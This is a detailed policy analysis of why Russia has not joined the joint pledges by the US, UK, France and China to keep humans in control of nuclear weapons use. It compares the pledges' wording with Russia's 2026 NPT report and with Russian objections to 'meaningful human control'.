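# Russia's refusal to join pledges on human control of nuclear weapons

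## What have the other nuclear powers pledged, and in what sense is Russia absent?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and several have publicly promised that people will keep control over their use, however automated the related systems become. The United States, Britain and France made this promise together in August 2022, and the presidents of the United States and China affirmed a shorter version in November 2024. Russia has joined neither text, nor any other joint pledge by nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use. Whether that amounts to a refusal depends on what anyone offered Russia and how Russia answered, and for some of these texts there is no public record of an offer.

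### The basic terms

A decision to use nuclear weapons passes through a long chain of people and equipment. Satellites and radars detect what may be an attack. Computers and analysts work out what it is, officers brief the leader, the leader chooses to respond or wait, and communication links carry any order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers. Specialists call this system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and command execution among its functions. Artificial intelligence could be used at any of these points, most of which come before or after the leader's decision.

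A human is "in the loop" when a system cannot take a given action until a person authorises it. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, traces the usual definition to the US Department of Defense in 2012. It contrasts the phrase with a human "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it, and with full automation, which involves no person. The 2012 definition concerns a weapon that engages targets. It fits nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) a little awkwardly, because NC3 includes many actions and a person may be in the loop for some but not others.

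The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Diplomats call them the P5, because they also hold the five permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and call France, the United Kingdom and the United States the P3. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons without that recognition. The treaty's parties normally hold a Review Conference every five years to examine how states are carrying it out. The tenth was due in 2020, but the pandemic delayed it, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2021). It opened in New York on 1 August 2022.

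### What the pledges cover

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the 2022 promise in a single sentence of *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a three-page working paper for that conference. The promise is the seventh of nine measures listed for reducing the risk of nuclear war. The three governments promise "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, and describe this as long-standing policy. The paper does not mention artificial intelligence, so the promise applies equally to older kinds of automation.

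Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made an even shorter statement when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

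The 2022 sentence covers more than the Lima sentence. Suppose that software combines satellite and radar data, classifies the result as a missile attack, and sends that warning to a president with no analyst in between, and the president then decides what to do. On a plain reading, this arrangement satisfies the Lima sentence because a human made the decision, but it does not satisfy the 2022 sentence, because telling a president that an attack is under way is surely an action critical to *informing* the decision, and no person had control of it. Similarly, if a machine took the president's order and launched the missiles with no crew involved, a human would still have made the decision, but nobody would have been involved in *executing* it.

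The three Western governments promised that they *will* maintain human control, while Biden and Xi affirmed a *need* to maintain it. Neither text defines "control" or provides a way to check compliance, and the three Western governments can decide for themselves which steps count as "critical".

The wording varies even within the US government. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, included in an Arms Control Association factsheet of American texts, keeps a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. The factsheet also includes a defence act for fiscal year 2025, in which Congress asks for "positive human actions" in the execution of those decisions, but the quoted passage doesn't mention informing the president. The Trump administration's report to the 2026 Review Conference returned to "informing and executing",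 the longer wording that the Biden administration had first signed.

The 2022 formula also spread beyond the P3. In September 2024 a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI repeated it almost word for word in its "Blueprint for Action". About 60 of the roughly 100 countries present endorsed the blueprint, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Pakistan was among them, but China was not. Two months later Xi accepted the Lima sentence. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Beijing found the narrower wording easier to accept or preferred to deal with Washington alone. Either way, a state's absence from the long formula, including Russia's, is weak evidence about whether it would accept the short one.

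The US State Department's 2023 political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 54 states had endorsed by the spring of 2024, is sometimes confused with these pledges. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, points out in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the declaration's original draft contained the 2022 formula on nuclear weapons, but the published version does not. The declaration therefore commits its endorsers to nothing on nuclear use, so a state that stays out of it has not thereby refused the nuclear pledge.

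### Where Russia stood each time

The August 2022 working paper was a P3 document from the start. No public source settles whether the three governments asked Russia to co-sponsor it, but a serious invitation is hard to imagine, because the opening paragraph condemns Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression against Ukraine" and its "reckless nuclear actions", language no Russian diplomat could have signed. A P5 text on nuclear risk had been possible seven months earlier. The same paragraph reaffirms that text, a joint statement of 3 January 2022 in which the leaders of all five states, including Russia, agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

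The paper presented its list of measures, including the sentence on human control, as elements that the whole conference might endorse. In that loose sense, the offer was open to every party to the treaty. But the 2022 conference ended without a consensus document, as did the ones before and after it.

The closest thing on record to a direct request to Russia came on 2 May 2024, when Paul Dean, a senior State Department official for arms control, gave an online briefing to journalists in the Asia-Pacific region. A reporter asked whether Washington would press China to keep a human as the final decision maker in the use of force, given the speed of cyberattacks. Dean said he wasn't sure whether the reporter had nuclear weapons in mind, but he addressed them anyway. He recalled the commitment that the United States had made with Britain and France and added, "We would welcome a similar statement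 by China and the Russian Federation." He said such a statement would be very welcome "in a P5 context" (U.S. State Department, *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean*, 2024).

No direct Russian answer has surfaced publicly in English or Russian, though one may have been given privately. The News International, another Pakistani newspaper, reported the next day that the Chinese defence ministry had given no immediate comment, and it included no comment from Moscow. A month later, Liang and Kuramitsu (2024), in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, described the American appeal to both countries but mentioned no Russian response. In late June, the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov, who handles arms control, was asked in Moscow about nuclear security in an age of AI competition. Reuters reported that he said Russia's work on nuclear deterrence would ensure its security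 for decades to come, a claim about the strength of the arsenal that did not address Dean's point.

Dean's reference to the P5 matters because Russia was chairing that forum at the time. The five have met since 2009 in the P5 process, which has a rotating chair. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces press releases for two meetings that Russia chaired in 2024, in Riyadh on 29 February and in Geneva on 23 July, less than twelve weeks after Dean spoke. Russia therefore had a venue and some control over its agenda. But the press releases give little more than dates and participants' names, and they don't mention artificial intelligence. Neither does the Chinese account of a P5 meeting on nuclear doctrines that December, nor the British account of the meetings Britain has chaired since. In GCSP's *High-Level Roundtable Interface between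 Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command*, an expert roundtable recommended that the P5's experts take up the subject. There is no public sign that any of the five has proposed a draft pledge to the others.

According to Fortune (2024), the organisers of the September 2024 meeting in Seoul left Russia off the invitation list because of its invasion of Ukraine. The Lima text of November 2024 came from a meeting between the United States and China, and nothing suggests that either sought a Russian signature. The White House readout mentions Russia only when describing Biden's criticism of it over the war.

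In December 2025, Russia voted against UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, which called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. The United States, Britain and France also voted against it.

### Four meanings of "refusal"

The claim that Russia refuses the pledge could mean that Russia is not a party to a text, was not invited to join, declined a request, or voted no. Turning down a specific request reveals a good deal about a state's views, while the lack of an invitation reveals nothing about them. The table sets out what the public record supports.

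| Text or request | Russia not a party | Russia not invited | Russia declined | Russia voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | Documented | Unknown | No evidence | No separate vote |
| Dean's appeal, May 2024 | No joint text to join | No: Dean asked in public | No reply found | No vote |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Documented | Documented | Had no offer to decline | Russia not present |
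| Biden–Xi text, November 2024 | Documented | No invitation known | No evidence | No vote |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Not a text for signature | Took part as a UN member | No specific request known | Documented |

Most readers probably take "refusal" in the third sense, which has the least support. The argument for treating Russia's silence after May 2024 as a refusal is roughly that states often decline a request by not answering it. The United States asked publicly, Russia chaired the forum that Dean named, and a matching statement would have taken only a sentence, but Russia did not make one.

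There is something to this, but the request was made only in passing, in answer to a question about something else at a briefing for journalists on another continent, and no draft text is known to have followed. China also gave no public reply to the appeal, yet six months later it joined Biden in affirming human control. By contrast, Russia plainly did refuse a US proposal on long-range nuclear weapons. In September 2023 the United States sent Moscow a diplomatic note proposing ways forward on limiting these weapons after the New START treaty expired. Russia rejected it three months later, citing US support for Ukraine, as the American official Mallory Stewart told Kimball and Giacomo (2024) in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*. As far as anyone outside the governments can tell, there has been no written proposal, reply or stated reason in the case of the human-control pledge.

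Russia voted no in December 2025, but that vote is poor evidence that it opposes the principle of human control, because three of the nine states that voted no had written the 2022 pledge themselves.

Dean had also asked only for a "similar statement", which Russia could have made alone. Russia came close two years later, when it wrote in its report to the 2026 Review Conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. This unilateral statement describes Russia's own practice and promises nothing to other states. It has nonetheless changed how outsiders count the states that affirm human control. In June 2025 Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they would keep human control over nuclear use. They cited no Russian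 text for this. By July 2026 the Arms Control Association credited all five NPT nuclear-weapon states, including Russia, with affirming the principle, along with India and Pakistan.

Specialists had expected this. Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, concluded in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) that all five already agreed with keeping humans in the loop, though she found it unclear how far their interpretations overlapped. If she is right, Russia accepts human control in some form, and the main question is why it has never said so jointly with another state.

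### The reasons that analysts give

Analysts point to four possible reasons. Most of them were explaining related matters, such as a UN vote or a stalled treaty, rather than Russia's lack of a pledge, so each reason applies here only by inference.

- Russia may object to the forum. Mennesson and Harjani report that it opposed the 2025 resolution on the ground that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly does. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* describes a similar insistence on one preferred venue in the separate talks on autonomous weapons. A difficulty for this explanation is that Dean had proposed the P5, which is where Russia says the discussion belongs.
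- It may object to the wording. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because they lack a clear definition in international law. "Human control and involvement", the phrase in the 2022 paper, has no agreed definition either.
- Its own systems may make the promise awkward. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, known in the West as "Dead Hand", as a backup for sending a launch order after an attack had destroyed the leadership. An article in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence and security, treats it as a precedent for Russia automating nuclear use. No named analyst seems to have argued in print that Perimeter is why Russia stays out of the pledge, so for now this is a plausible guess without an owner.
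- The war in Ukraine may have closed off agreement of any kind. Kimball and Giacomo write that Russia refused to engage on a successor to New START until the United States withdrew its support for Ukraine. Arms controllers call this linkage, making agreement on one question depend on progress on others. If Moscow applies it to nuclear talks in general, a joint sentence on human control would be caught up in it, even if nobody in the Russian government objects to what the sentence says.

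## What have Russian officials said about human control of nuclear weapons?

None of these four reasons comes from a Russian official explaining why Russia stays out of the human-control pledge. Officials have made only brief, scattered statements on the subject. Published doctrine reserves the decision on nuclear use to the president, and a deputy foreign minister has at least twice answered questions involving AI. Russia's national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference then included three sentences on human judgment in its nuclear forces. Their interpretation matters a lot because they are the only known Russian text about keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons as technology changes.

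### What doctrine reserves to the president

Two published documents set out when Russia might use nuclear weapons, and under both, the president decides whether to use them. The current Military Doctrine dates from December 2014. The Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence, which some translators call the "Foundations", goes into more detail. Vladimir Putin approved its current version on 19 November 2024, three days after Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima. He had announced the revision in September, so it wasn't a reply to them.

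This rule reserves the decision for the president, so a general, a submarine captain or an allied government may not make it. It does not limit what machines may do before or after that decision.

Under the 2024 policy, for example, Russia may consider using nuclear weapons if it receives reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to its territory or an ally's. The rule would allow software to do all the work of establishing that the information is reliable, as long as the president still made the decision. It would also allow a machine to carry out the order without a crew.

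It is harder to say who decides when a president switches on a system that will launch later if certain conditions are met. One could argue that the president has already made the decision, or that the president has only handed it to a machine. The question arises with Perimeter, and the doctrine's wording does not settle it.

American documents treat presidential authority and human involvement separately. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review names the president as the one who decides, and separately promises to keep a human in the loop. The second statement would be unnecessary if presidential authority already guaranteed human involvement. Russia's 2026 report may make the same distinction, because it mentions the president's authority first and then adds a separate sentence about human involvement.

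### Two answers from Sergei Ryabkov

Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, gave his assurance about nuclear deterrence in an age of AI at a conference in Moscow on 25 June 2024. (The date follows from The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Moscow nuclear ready for AI era* (2024), which was in print on Thursday 27 June and placed the remarks on Tuesday.)

In the English quotations in Reuters' *Russia has nuclear advances for an AI era, top arms control diplomat*, he then warned that Western governments underestimated Russia's readiness to defend its interests, and that "their side may make a mistake. We will try not to." He meant a political mistake, in which a government misreads Russia's resolve. He did not mention that a machine might raise a false alarm or act without a person, which is the kind of failure the pledges are meant to prevent.

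Ryabkov also spoke of keeping the world from "sliding into nuclear chaos". Another version of the agency's story, by Dmitry Antonov, shows that he was referring to a comment by Alexei Arbatov, a prominent arms control expert, and not to AI. Arbatov had suggested that chaos could follow if Russia and the United States did not talk to each other about strategic stability.

Ryabkov was answering a question about whether Russia could keep up, and nobody is reported to have asked him about human control. His remarks therefore don't amount to a rejection of Paul Dean's public appeal to Russia and China, though they came less than eight weeks after it. The exchange suggests that he thought of AI and nuclear weapons mainly as a matter of competition between arsenals.

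AI came up again when Ryabkov met students at the Foreign Ministry. The PIR Center, a Russian research organisation that works on nuclear non-proliferation, published excerpts in English as *From the NPT to Outer Space* (2025) and said it would not release the full transcript. When a student asked about a possible treaty on conventional weapons, particularly drones, Ryabkov replied that arms control was in difficulty partly because "technologies are evolving much faster than diplomacy and political thought can keep pace". He called AI "the most vivid example".

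This could be an argument either for agreeing on simple principles before the technology advances further or for waiting until governments understand what they would be agreeing to. Ryabkov drew neither conclusion in that answer, and went on to say that new conventional arms control was possible only in the distant future.

### The passage in the 2026 report

Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, writes in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that Russia published an advance version of its national report on 2 March 2026. The fullest English text of the relevant passage is in Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter commentary written shortly before the conference opened on 27 April.

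According to the passage, the Military Doctrine and the Basic Principles give the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its central claim is that Russia continuously "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including "strict control at the level of the country's highest military and political leadership". It adds that this approach "remains an absolute constant" as technology advances.

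The published translations differ. The Arms Control Association quotes the second sentence in what it labels an unofficial machine translation, where human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" and the leadership exercises "strict oversight" instead of "strict control". Strategic Simplicity does not identify its translator. Its quotations contain phrases such as "non-nuclear member States", with the capital letter that UN translators use, so this may be the official English version, but that is a guess. In the newsletter, Russia doubts the value of "automatically increasing transparency", while Sokov's version has "mechanical enhancement of transparency". Sokov was working from the advance version and expected changes in the final one, so some differences in the English could reflect changes in the Russian.

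Neither the newsletter nor the Association gives the Russian wording, and searches in English and Russian don't turn up the UN document. The most likely source of the trouble is the noun *kontrol'*, which can mean control in the English sense but in official Russian often means checking or supervision. Russian diplomats do use it for the idea of human control. Konstantin Vorontsov (2026), in *Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации*, a speech to the UN Disarmament Commission on 13 April, used the phrase "контроль человека" (human control) about military AI in general, though he did not apply it to nuclear command. The speech is available in Russian, so its wording is not in doubt.

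The choice between "control" and "oversight" matters a little, because a leader who oversees rather than controls a process might step in only when something goes wrong. That is closer to a human "on the loop" than "in the loop". But the disputed word describes only the top leadership's role. The broader claim, that human involvement and judgment are decisive, is nearly the same in both translations.

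It is also unclear whether the passage is about machines at all. In another part of the report, quoted by Strategic Simplicity, Russia responds to doubts about the nuclear weapons it has deployed in Belarus. It states that control over them is centralised "in all cases and on a permanent basis" and that it does not transfer this control to anyone. The phrase "strict control" by the highest leadership is similar. Taken alone, the first two sentences of the human-judgment passage could be a standard assurance that no ally or rogue commander can use Russian weapons.

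The third sentence makes that reading unlikely, because technological progress would be an odd thing to bring up to reassure people about Belarus. The passage, as quoted, does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", but Russian military writers count AI as part of such progress. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* quotes Vasily Burenok, who heads a Russian military research institute, calling the development of AI systems one of the main avenues of "scientific and technological progress". So the drafters were probably thinking of AI among other things.

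The passage also seems to be new. Much of the report repeats older policy documents, including the 2021 National Security Strategy and the 2023 Foreign Policy Concept, but Strategic Simplicity reports no other instance of this passage, which suggests that Russia chose to add it. Non-nuclear states had been asking for something of the kind. A few months earlier, the General Assembly had adopted Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command despite Russia's vote against it, and the Non-Aligned Movement, the New Agenda Coalition (a group of states that favour disarmament) and Brazil raised the issue in their papers for the conference. A few sentences in a national report would be an easy way to respond, since they required no partner or negotiation. This motive is plausible, but no Russian official has confirmed it.

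### How the wording compares with the 2022 and 2024 texts

The table uses the newsletter's English for the Russian report.

| | US, British and French paper, August 2022 | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Russian national report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | "Sovereign decisions"; no office named | No office named | The president, under existing doctrine |
| What humans contribute | "Control and involvement" | "Control" | "Decisive" involvement and judgment; strict control by the top leadership |
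| Which actions | All those critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "The field of nuclear weapons"; no specific actions |
| Is AI named? | No | Not in the sentence itself, though the leaders discussed military AI alongside it | No; "technological progress" |
| Practice or promise | A promise about the future, presented as long-standing policy | A shared view of what is needed | A description of current practice, called an "absolute constant" |
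| To whom | All parties to the NPT, as language they might endorse | Each other | All parties to the NPT, in answer to a 2010 request for national reports |

The Russian wording is stricter than the other two in one respect, because only it mentions judgment. An officer who approves whatever a computer recommends is involved in the process and formally controls it, but is hardly exercising judgment, let alone decisive judgment. However, according to the Arms Control Association, Russia has opposed putting "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements because the phrase lacks a clear legal definition. The quoted passage doesn't define judgment either, so Moscow may accept an undefined term as long as no one else interprets it.

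The 2022 sentence is stricter about which actions need a person. The Russian passage refers to "the field of nuclear weapons", which could include everything from maintenance to launch. If human judgment only has to be decisive in the field as a whole, machines can do a great deal within it. Some of this is harmless. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* describes a model for weighing diagnostic features, intended for various weapons and equipment of Russia's missile forces, and few people would insist on human control over finding faults in a launcher. But warning, planning and the transmission of orders fall between fault-finding and a launch order, and the Russian passage doesn't specify which of these must involve a person.

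The 2022 sentence appears to rule out software that warns a president of an attack with no analyst in between. The Russian passage probably doesn't, because the president could still reject the warning, which would make the president's judgment decisive. On this point, the Russian text is closer to the Lima sentence than to the Western one.

The largest difference is that the three Western governments wrote that they *will* maintain human control, while Russia wrote in the present tense that it *ensures* human involvement and that its approach *remains* constant. "Absolute constant" comes close to a promise, since nobody would call a policy that while openly planning to change it, but it still describes only the current policy. If Russia automated more of its nuclear forces next year, other governments could call the passage outdated or false, but they would struggle to argue that Russia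 had broken a promise to them.

Britain made a commitment on its own in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, two months before the joint paper. In the passage quoted by the Arms Control Association, the British government wrote that "we will ensure" human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. It also strongly encouraged the other nuclear-weapon states to make similar commitments. Russia's passage also stresses political control, but only the British text mentions AI, concerns the future and invites other states to follow.

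Such promises can be legally binding. In 1974, in the *Nuclear Tests* cases, the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests, although no other state had promised anything in return. The court looked for an intention to be bound, which is hard to find in a description of current practice. The Western paper and the Lima statement are probably not legally binding either, so they differ from the Russian report mainly in what other governments can politically expect.

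Russia has used firmer wording on other arms control issues. After New START expired in February 2026, it said it would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did not exceed them, as Sokov notes for the European Leadership Network. In his April speech, Vorontsov also promoted a political commitment not to be the first to place weapons in outer space, which 37 states had joined. Russia could have made a similar statement about its future conduct or a political commitment on human control, but it only described its position. This suggests that it wanted to avoid taking on an obligation, though the drafters may simply have been following the conventions of a national report.

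The passage on human judgment has one advantage over the offer on New START in that it is unconditional. Russia does not make human control of its own weapons depend on American behaviour, although elsewhere in the same report it ties risk reduction to the wider security situation.

### Does the report count as affirming the principle?

The Arms Control Association counts Russia among the five NPT nuclear-weapon states that "have announced or made commitments affirming the principle" of human control. That wording could cover either a joint promise or a government's account of its own practice. The Association describes the consensus among the five as "broad but loose" and finds no active discussions between the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into effect.

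Strategic Simplicity goes a bit further, calling the Russian passage a statement similar to those of 2022 and 2024 and expressing hope that it might open "an area of potential alignment" at the conference. Sokov doesn't mention the passage in his review of Russia's positions. He discusses what the report contains on transparency, nuclear sharing and communication links, and he expected no joint statements from the P5. His omission is weak evidence, since he was covering a whole conference in a short commentary, but it suggests that not every specialist saw the passage as a shift in policy.

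As a matter of form, the passage is a unilateral statement and not a joint pledge, and nobody seems to dispute that.

The Association seems right that Russia has affirmed the *principle* of human control. The usual case for counting China rests on the Lima sentence, in which Xi agreed that there is a need for human control. Russia went further in one way, because it claimed to meet that need already. It would be inconsistent to accept China's statement of need as an affirmation but dismiss Russia's statement of practice. Unlike Russia, however, China has a partner in its statement, since it and the United States can each cite the Lima sentence to the other, however vague it is.

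Governments now often make these statements in national reports too. France recalled the 2022 promise in its report to the 2026 conference, and the Trump administration renewed the American promise in its report in May. Russia and the United States thus submitted written positions on human control to the same conference within about three months of each other. The American text is clearer about which actions need a person, and it concerns the future. As far as the public record shows, neither government proposed combining the two positions.

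All this makes it harder to argue that Russia stays out of joint pledges because it rejects human control. A government that rejected the principle would have little reason to describe it, unprompted, as an absolute constant. The passage could be insincere, and no outsider can check it, but the same is true of the Western and Chinese statements.

### No stated reason for staying out

If Moscow had meant the passage as an opening for talks, the Review Conference was the obvious place to draw attention to it. In the general debate on 29 April 2026, the head of the Russian delegation was Ambassador-at-Large Andrey Belousov, who is not the defence minister of the same name. Belousov (2026), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, spoke at length about Iran, New START, and British and French nuclear policy. He referred delegates to the national report for the steps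 that Russia had taken under the treaty, but he did not mention AI or human control. He also read out a greeting from Putin, which covered disarmament and nuclear energy and did not touch on either subject. (The English text is marked as an unofficial translation.)

No Russian official is known to have explained why Russia has not joined the 2022 promise or made a joint statement like the one in Lima. The closest to an explanation is Vorontsov's criticism of the series of summits that produced the Seoul blueprint. He called the summits destructive and argued that documents drawn up in a narrow circle could not serve as a basis for further work. He did not discuss the blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons.

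In his conversation with the students, Ryabkov gave a more general explanation of Russian caution about joint documents. He was talking about the final documents of arms control conferences, and human control of nuclear weapons did not come up in that exchange. In the PIR Center's translation, he complained that Western states kept inserting political language unrelated to the subject, and said Russia would not accept wording that was "absolutely unacceptable to us just for the sake of creating a document". His complaint fits the 2022 paper well, since its opening paragraph condemns Russia's war in Ukraine, but it does not explain why Russia has not offered a one-sentence text of its own.

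These are only a handful of statements. A Russian-language search for Ryabkov's remarks on AI and nuclear weapons finds no explanation for Russia's refusal to join the pledges. A similar search for remarks by Putin, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov and the commanders of the missile forces could still find one, so it would be wrong to conclude that none of them has explained the refusal.

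In a statement on nuclear disarmament on 5 May, the Russian Federation (2026) told delegates that its proposed elements for any final document were in two of its working papers for the conference, WP.38 and WP.39. If Russia ever proposed language for all the treaty's parties based on its sentence on human judgment, the proposal should be in those papers.

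## Does Russia object to the forums and the wording, or to the principle?

Russian diplomats have written much more about military AI in general than about AI and nuclear weapons. Since the spring of 2025 they have sent the United Nations two long position papers on military AI and explained several of their votes there. These texts help to test two proposed reasons for Russia's absence from the joint pledges: that it dislikes the forums where other states drafted them, and that it dislikes the wording. Russia does object to both. It accepts human control as a principle but wants to decide for itself what counts as control, and it prefers forums where nobody can outvote it. Neither objection explains very well why it has not agreed on a single sentence with the United States or China.

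### The legal case against "meaningful human control"

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, and asked governments for their views. Russia's reply carries the date 10 April 2025 in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), the report that collected the answers. The reply never mentions nuclear weapons. (Russia had voted against the draft resolution in committee. The UN's translators nonetheless have it "welcoming" the resolution, while in the Russian Federation's own unofficial translation it merely "notes" it, which fits the vote better.)

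In the reply, Russia calls human control over AI-based weapons "an important limitation" and says that people always remain responsible for decisions to use force. But it objects equally to the phrases "meaningful human control" and "forms and degrees of human involvement", to "context-appropriate" human control, and to a group of technical standards that includes predictability and explainability. Russia had already rejected "meaningful human control" and a similar phrase about human involvement in an earlier reply on autonomous weapons, so it probably did not devise the objection with nuclear pledges in mind.

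Russia considers it inappropriate to bring the terms "into the discussion" at all, because they "generally have no legal bearing" and only politicise the talks. This objection is broader than the lack of a clear legal definition, which is how the Arms Control Association summarises it. Writing a definition would therefore not resolve Russia's objection.

The full argument is spread over several Russian texts and runs roughly as follows.

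1. The law of war already applies to weapons that use AI. Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, pointed to its bans on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, which hold whatever the weapon.
2. This law binds people, not machines, as the Russian Federation (2026) put it in a working paper that June. Somebody is therefore always answerable. In the 2025 reply, this is the official who gives a system its task and orders its use.
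3. States must already check whether a new weapon would be lawful, under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The article does not prescribe a method or oblige a state to publish the result, and Russia regards this flexibility as a strength.
4. Governments have not agreed on what an AI weapon is, or even on what AI is. Until they do, nobody can tell what a new restriction would cover, so it is too early to negotiate one.
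5. Standards such as "responsible" use are subjective, and someone would have to judge whether a given state meets them. Russia expects a group of leading countries to write the standards to suit themselves and to use them to hold back "undesirable" rivals.

Campaigners for restricting autonomous weapons often reply to this argument by citing "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", which treaties on the law of war invoke for cases that their specific rules do not cover. Russia answers that such principles cannot justify a restriction on their own.

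Many governments would accept the first two steps. The last one is weaker, because the law of war relies on terms that call for judgment. Russia accepts the rule against attacks that would cause "excessive" civilian harm compared with the military advantage, though no treaty puts a number on "excessive". It also treats "reliability" inconsistently, rejecting it as a concept for discussion while putting increased reliability first in its own list of ways to exercise human control. Russia appears to object less to vagueness itself than to who would apply the vague term, and to whom.

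Even if the legal argument were sound, it would have little bearing on the nuclear pledges, because neither uses the phrase "meaningful human control". The 2022 paper promises human "control and involvement". Russia might object to "involvement", given what it wrote in 2025, although it used that word itself in its 2026 report to the NPT conference. The Lima text refers only to "human control", the term Russia prefers.

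American diplomats have also resisted the phrase "meaningful human control" in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's directive on such weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. The United States still joined both nuclear pledges.

### What Russia would count as control

The more serious difficulty is what Russia means by human control. In its 2025 reply, Russia would leave the "forms and methods" of control to each state, and it says direct control need not be the only option. It lists eight methods. Some are what most people would expect, such as stepping in promptly to switch a system off. Others are trained operators, tests in realistic conditions, and limits on targets, area and operating time. The list also includes monitoring how factories make the parts and how the system is scrapped.

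Suppose a system could launch a missile without anyone's approval. It has been thoroughly tested, it is restricted to certain targets and a few hours of operation, and trained officers can switch it off. By Russia's list, people would be controlling this system in at least five ways, even though no human would be in the loop. If the missile carried a nuclear warhead, the arrangement would clearly break the 2022 promise and probably contradict the Lima sentence.

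The one able to intervene may not be a person. Russia writes that the design should let "a human operator or an upper-level control system" intervene. Russia's own translation uses almost the same words, so the wording is not a UN translation error. The "upper-level control system" could be a command post staffed by officers, but it could also be another computer.

Russia wrote this about military AI in general, and there is no evidence that it applies the list to nuclear launch, which its doctrine reserves to the president. Still, the list shows how two governments could both agree to "human control" and mean quite different things. A Western drafter who knew of the list would have reason to ask for additional wording, and Russia would then have reason to object to it.

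There is a similar mismatch over information. Russia recommends reducing risk by, among other things, giving priority to AI in gathering and processing information for military decisions. In nuclear command, this is the "informing" stage that the 2022 promise covers. The two positions are compatible if analysts use AI and check its output. But Russia presents this use of AI as relatively safe, while the 2022 promise includes a safeguard for it.

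Russia keeps the same approach in its working paper of June 2026, which says that states set the forms of control nationally and that control is "not necessarily ensured exclusively through direct control". Russia doesn't repeat its objection to "meaningful human control" by name in the paper, though it still rejects "reliability, explainability and traceability". The omission is weak evidence of a softer position, because the paper mostly comments on numbered paragraphs of a UN report and Russia may have had no occasion to bring up the phrase.

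### Where Russia is willing to talk

Russia prefers to discuss military AI in a group of government experts that meets in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. It decides by consensus, so any government can block a text. Russia also values the group because the main developers of autonomous weapons take part, and because it thinks the group fairly balances humanitarian concerns and "legitimate defence interests".

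In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including Russia, approved a set of guiding principles by consensus. Under one of them, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Russia maintains that its own law takes full account of the principles. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States are also parties, so all five NPT nuclear-weapon states have endorsed the text. It concerns autonomous weapons and contains no specific commitment on nuclear ones, but it is some of the best evidence that Russia does not object to the principle of human control.

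Russia has been much less willing to accept binding rules. In November 2024 it voted against a General Assembly draft on autonomous weapons, opposed ten of its paragraphs individually and called its aim unacceptable, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). Two years later, the parties to the convention met in Geneva to decide whether to start talks on a binding agreement. Most of the 128 parties were in favour, but Russia, the United States and Israel argued that existing law was enough, as Reuters reported in The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

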